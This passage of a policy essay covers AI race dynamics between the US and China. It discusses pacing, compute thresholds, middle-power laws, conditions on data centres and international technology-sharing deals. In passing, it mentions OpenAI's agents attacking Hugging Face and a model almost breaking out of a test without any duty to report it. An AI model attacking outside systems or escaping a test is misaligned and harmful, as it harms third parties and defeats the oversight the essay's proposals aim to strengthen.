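All these calculations assume that the United States would slow down if its lead were large enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts it. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls and rules against distillation would extend the American lead and make the country more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

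Qian thinks the problem is mostly psychological. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people find other reasons to worry, such as China's talent, electricity, data or success in using AI. She argues that these advantages are often exaggerated or have little effect on the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra electricity can't make up for missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

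People draw opposite conclusions from the same lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Parrack concludes that a lead of a few months and a large compute advantage leave time to spare.

American companies have helped create the anxiety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI labs, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration telling him "America Must Win the AI War".

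A government could answer Qian's objection by setting a minimum lead in advance. If the lead were seven months and the minimum three, it could let companies run at half speed for eight months before reviewing the decision, even if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. But it would first need to agree on how to measure the lead. Before GLM 5.2 came out in June, one analysis cited by Hindustan Times found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. With the same three-month minimum, the slowdown might have to end within two months if the government relied on public tests, but could last at least ten if it relied on private ones.

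### Meta and the voluntary agreement

Zuckerberg no longer uses China as his main argument. In a post in September, he said each company should slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for the rest of the industry. He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" and hadn't asked anyone else to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators, so he accepts something like Amodei's first step but rejects the second.

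Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that customers won't use AI agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. "Any lab that doesn’t focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. He repeated his opposition to an industry-wide slowdown later that month (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes further and wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

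Customers punish failures they notice, but they have less reason to care about harm to strangers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a customer whose own tasks went well might never have complained. Liability covers some of that harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right.

Zuckerberg also promised to spend the "significant majority" of Meta's compute on serving people rather than on racing to have AI improve itself. This commitment is useful, but it limits only the share of compute that goes to such research, not how fast the research proceeds. A company that doubles its compute can double its research without changing that share, and Meta is buying chips very quickly.

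Forlini went too far in concluding that Meta made pacing hopeless when it drew close to the best models in October. Forlini argued that coordinated efforts are "doomed to fail if one party doesn't comply", but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing a high enough hazard slows down for a while even if its rival never will. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint still achieves more than a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic's six-week delay also came after Meta's release.

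Meta's arrival at the frontier makes a voluntary agreement much less stable. While Meta was clearly behind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have slowed down a little without losing customers to it. Now, if they slowed down, they could lose customers within weeks. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has a significant lead, so a strong Meta weakens that promise too. A law would remove the problem among American companies, since Meta would have to obey it too, but Trump's opposition makes one unlikely soon.

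### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that the leaders want to slow down because they are ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions but doesn't adopt a cynical reading of Amodei's essay as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft with US regulators for a possible share listing. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

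The critics can find some support in Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is exactly what a company in front would want. But motives don't settle much here, because Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition suits their businesses equally well. In September Zuckerberg's company was still trying to catch up, and Huang sells the chips.

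The design of the rule matters more. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and the follower 80. If a law lets every developer advance by at most two points a month, the follower stays 20 points behind while the law lasts. If the law restricts only systems above 100, the follower can catch up freely, and the leader bears nearly all the burden. Amodei's plan is about frontier companies, so for American followers it looks closer to the second design. For Chinese developers the Global Times has a better case, since Amodei would keep their chips scarce while asking their government to cooperate.

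Fixed costs could protect the leaders under either design. A team of embedded evaluators and a yearly audit might take a trivial share of Anthropic's revenue but a painful share of a small company's. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by exempting developers well below the frontier, as long as their models are not dangerous in themselves.

### Catching up and overtaking

A follower that catches up can do what the leader could already do, but it has not overtaken the leader until it can do something the leader can't. If the leaders slow down, followers will almost certainly do some catching up, and observers could easily mistake this for the beginning of a Chinese victory.

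Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* defines a lead as a set of tasks that a skilled user can finish with one side's models but not with the other's. By that definition, China already has a lead, because anyone who needs to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission has to use an open one. Testers would need to set aside such differences in access to find out which side has the more capable technology.

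Testing whether China had overtaken the United States would also require private tasks that neither side had trained on, and access to the leaders' unreleased models. If a Chinese model regularly completed tasks that no American model, released or unreleased, could complete, China would have overtaken on those tasks. A higher score on a public ranking wouldn't establish this, especially if the leaders were delaying releases for a long time. Evaluators embedded in the companies could run the private tests without the companies having to release their models.

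The follower's speed after it catches up is the most informative thing to watch, because one good test result would be little evidence of a lasting lead. If its progress slows by about half once it has nothing left to copy, as Parrack's estimate implies, the Americans could regain the lead by speeding up again. If it continues at its old speed, it never depended much on the leader, and the Americans would have less room to slow down than Parrack and ChinaTalk think.

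## What conditions could make new computing capacity safer?

Most governments behind the frontier have little influence over how fast the leaders move, but they decide who uses the computers they pay for and the terms on which companies may build data centres in their country. Small changes to those terms cost little, and some governments have already made them. Plans for rivals or allies to stop competing have much less support, mainly theory and a partial precedent in nuclear weapons.

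### Computing time reserved for safety work

A government can set aside part of a public supercomputer for people who test AI models or study how to control them. University and government researchers can then run experiments that would otherwise need a developer's budget. Britain reserves some of its AI Research Resource for the AI Security Institute.

Reserving a modest share of a machine's chips is enough for a lot of testing. A tenth of Isambard-AI is about 540 chips, which could run eight copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. Other users would lose about 4.7 million chip hours a year, and start-ups alone could use the whole machine.

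Testers who own chips still need the developer's permission to test a closed model. They can download an open-weight model themselves, but only once everyone else can too. They can therefore find out what a published model can do, but they can't prevent its publication unless the developer gives it to them earlier.

Public compute for safety research could also free a company's own chips for other work. Suppose a company uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety and the government gives it the same amount again. Its safety compute doubles if it keeps using its own 5 per cent for safety. But it could instead move its existing safety work to the public machine, do no more of it than before, and use the freed 5 per cent to make its models more capable. Governments can avoid this by giving the compute to universities and public institutes that publish their results.

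Published results can also make followers safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, each as a separate source of catastrophe. The follower has its own stock of safety knowledge because the leader's pacing doesn't cover the follower's safety practices.

Testing bodies need the power to act on their results. Almost none of those covered in Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions have it. The survey found 23 provisions that set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring any company to take a test.

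### Why compute thresholds miss efficient followers

Some laws impose duties on any developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute. Belfield would first require such developers to notify the government before a large training run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually, possibly, to get approval. Small developers would be exempt, and complying would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.

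Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is California's threshold, and applies two of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
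|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

At either rate, a follower that reproduces the capability a year later uses far less compute than the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 used an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/24 of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-5, on Epoch's speculative estimate, but not DeepSeek-V3.2. A threshold low enough to cover both would also cover many weaker models whose developers used their compute less efficiently.

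A single threshold can't track both the frontier and a fixed danger, because it would have to rise over time to track the first and fall to track the second.

A more sensible rule would use compute to decide who must notify the government early, and capability tests to decide who faces the strictest duties. Regulators could also cover particular models that fall below the compute threshold, as EU law allows. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained, but this drawback matters less for followers, because regulators have already seen what the leader's equivalent model can do and know what to look for.

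### What middle powers require by law

Very few middle powers have binding rules for the companies that build AI models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law, and most of those apply to companies that use or distribute AI.

| Jurisdiction | What it has | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk assessment and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers |
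| South Korea | Risk management and assessment | Developers and companies that use their models |
| Australia | An online safety standard | Suppliers of internet services |
| Brazil | Rules on courts' own use of AI and on synthetic campaign material | Courts and distributors of the material |
| Kenya, Nigeria and Chile | Bills that would require developers to assess risks | Nobody yet |
| Canada | A safety institute and a voluntary code | Only companies that sign the code |

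The survey is inconsistent about South Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of Korea's 2025 Framework Act as one. Even with Article 30 included, only two of the 136 testing provisions bind the company that built the model.

The details are weak too. Ninety of those provisions involve companies assessing themselves, and only thirty allow for an independent assessor. Most of the provisions don't specify what counts as failing. Only four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three in New South Wales and one in India. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

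Incident reporting mostly relies on channels that governments set up for other purposes, and it applies mainly to companies that use AI. Schwab and colleagues also found no general duty to report near misses, and no way to report several small related incidents together as one serious incident. Many developers could therefore see a model almost break out of a test and not have to report it to anyone.

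### Conditions on chips, land and money

A government can set stricter terms in a contract than its laws require. If a company wants subsidised computing time, a fast building permit or permission to import chips, the government can ask for independent tests of its models, protection against theft and prompt reports of serious incidents. A company that breaks the terms would lose the benefit.

Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on oversight. Within a country, only developers that accept oversight could accumulate enough of these chips for a frontier training run. Internationally, a Secure Chips Agreement would deny them to countries whose regulation an International AI Agency hadn't certified. A register and random audits would help track the chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean the chip was being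 used for an undeclared training run.

The main risk for a trailing country that sets safety conditions is that companies will go elsewhere. If it can approve sites quickly, it can offer them faster approval in return for meeting the conditions. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie co-authors estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, out of a lifetime value of about $10 billion. At their discount rate of 6 per cent, that equals about $65 million a year for twelve years. An independent testing team costs tens of millions a year, so a company that got its site running a year earlier could pay for one and still gain financially.

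Britain and Australia already give some data centres priority. The Carnegie paper treats their policies as models for conditional fast lanes, but the conditions it suggests are about clean energy, grid upgrades and local economic benefits. The United Arab Emirates' deal for American chips is closer to what Belfield has in mind, though its best-known conditions are about China rather than AI accidents.

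Security may be the most important condition for a country that hosts a strong model. A poorly protected site abroad could become the easiest place to steal a leading model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three of RAND's five security levels. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined government takes level four or five.

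Some companies might welcome outside scrutiny. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress because each then worries less about a secret race. Conditions could still fail if a company trains its model in another country and uses the new site only to serve customers. A required test also wouldn't stop anything if no result counted as failing.

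### One shared project in place of several

Countries could also pool their money in one project instead of each paying for their own. If each project can have its own accident, one joint project is safer than several equally careful national ones. But it reduces risk only if it replaces the national projects rather than adding another developer.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the main AI and chip companies. The members would jointly order the next generation of chips and train a frontier model on a cluster in the United States. They would access the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country would receive its parameters. If this pilot went well, other frontier projects could join, and chipmakers might give the partnership priority. Belfield argues that the partnership's clear lead would give it time for safety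 work, and that having to consult allies would make reckless decisions harder.

He ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. In his judgment, it comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The feasibility ranking is hard to dispute. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which cost $400 billion in initial research and development and became notorious for overruns.

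Allies would share the cost, but the US government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but that would give them little protection if the model and most of the chips are in the United States. The Fable 5 suspension has made it harder to persuade allies to join such an arrangement, although a founding member might get firmer guarantees than an ordinary customer.

European governments already share research supercomputers, so pooling can work on a smaller scale. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries should pool just enough compute to make their AI governance commitments credible and their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible. This approach is more realistic than trying to match American spending, but it wouldn't reduce the number of frontier developers.

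### Sharing technology with a rival that leaves the race

Belfield's partnership excludes China. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a rival to leave the race by giving it technology.

In this model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gets a lasting benefit and the loser suffers lasting harm.

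Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of winning. Because only one state is experimenting, the expected number of accidents per period halves.

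When a lot depends on winning, the deal may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. If the gap is very small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is large, the leader has little reason to keep sharing. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would break the deal if it were one behind, and the leader would break it if the laggard were three or more behind. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little compared with the harm from accidents, any large enough gap can prevent a race.

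Stafford and Trager also explain why money may not work as well. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this, so it may never agree. If it receives technology instead, it stays close enough to start racing again. The technology deal can also hold under some secrecy, especially if transformative AI is many discoveries away or accidents are damaging.

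The main precedent for attaching conditions to new computing capacity is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return the treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, partly because of alliances. Some studies find that countries which received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

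Exchanging technology for promises is probably harder with AI than with nuclear power. A nuclear power station is easy to distinguish from a bomb, but a model that writes ordinary software can also help build a better model. Followers already get much of the leaders' older technology through distillation, without promising anything in return. American limits on chips and distillation would at least give the US government something to trade.

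Nobody knows whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size. Stafford and Trager measure this gap in discoveries rather than months. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the follower's lag from the time the leader could stop and still be ahead. That time is a better guide to the threat the follower poses. For example, if the leader stopped, a follower seven months behind and moving at three-quarters of the leader's old speed would need about nine months to catch up.

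### Middle powers acting against superintelligence

Most middle powers are too far behind the frontier to be paid to leave the race. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they put pressure on the countries still in it. Members of their coalition would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would grow from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence.

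The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. America's richer allies could easily meet the output condition. But the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have only about a tenth of the world's people, so they would probably need India or several other populous countries to join.

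The pressure is meant to bring countries into a system of verified limits on AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances but leave current, safe AI applications available, so a country's existing computers would still be useful for hospitals and government services.

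| Proposal | What a trailing country gives up | What it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager's exchange | Its own attempt to reach the frontier | The leader's older discoveries | The gap may be the wrong size |
| Belfield's partnership | Money and a separate national project | Access to a frontier model and some influence | Washington makes the decisions |
| Middle-power agreement | AI trade with countries outside it | A chance to stop superintelligence | The superpowers can retaliate |

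The middle-power agreement looks the riskiest. The United States could threaten members one at a time, and many rely on it for both defence and AI. Restricting AI imports could also leave members without the best models, the same loss that upset allied governments in June. Economic isolation may not be enough if a superpower believes superintelligence is close, as the proposal states. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a catastrophic war.

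### Moving data centres without building more

Carnegie's plan would require much less of governments. Winter-Levy and his co-authors want more of the world's data centres in democracies, but without "an overall acceleration in the AI buildout". They argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. The concern is reasonable, though the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026 involved American companies, which did disclose them.

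Most of the paper's domestic advice is about how governments can speed up construction, by clearing speculative requests from the queue for grid connections, issuing permits faster and helping manufacturers produce more transformers and turbines. Whether this adds to the world's computing capacity depends on whether chips or powered sites are scarcer. Suppose factories make 100 units of chips a year, and Europe adds powered sites for ten units. If there are already sites for 120 units, the new sites only change where the chips go. If there are sites for only 90, the new ones let another ten units run, and total new capacity rises by 11 per cent.

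The evidence is mixed on whether power or chips are scarcer. The Carnegie paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive saying that power is the biggest issue, but CNAS (2026) reports that companies planning ahead consistently name AI chip manufacturing as the main limit. If chips are the main limit, faster permits would mostly move capacity for now rather than add to it. Over several years they would probably add capacity, because chips are worth more when their owners can switch them on sooner, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand.

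Governments therefore can't rely on national building policy to do one without the other. Export rules are more likely to succeed, at least while chips are scarce, because a chip withheld from one country can go to another. The Carnegie paper suggests that democracies negotiate preferential access to chips among themselves, with shared standards for data centre security. But American controls already keep many of the best chips out of China, so new European sites might draw more capacity from Texas or Abu Dhabi than from China.

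Governments could let total computing capacity grow while limiting how much of it is used for capability research. Gan's model supports treating agreements between companies on research limits and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that exempting them from competition law would be harmless.

Moving a data centre to a democracy also doesn't change who runs it. According to the Carnegie paper, a Microsoft site in Kenya would still be largely a foreign operation, and Kenya wouldn't automatically control the models trained there. Kenya's bill on developers' duties hasn't passed, so for now any safety conditions would have to be in the contract.
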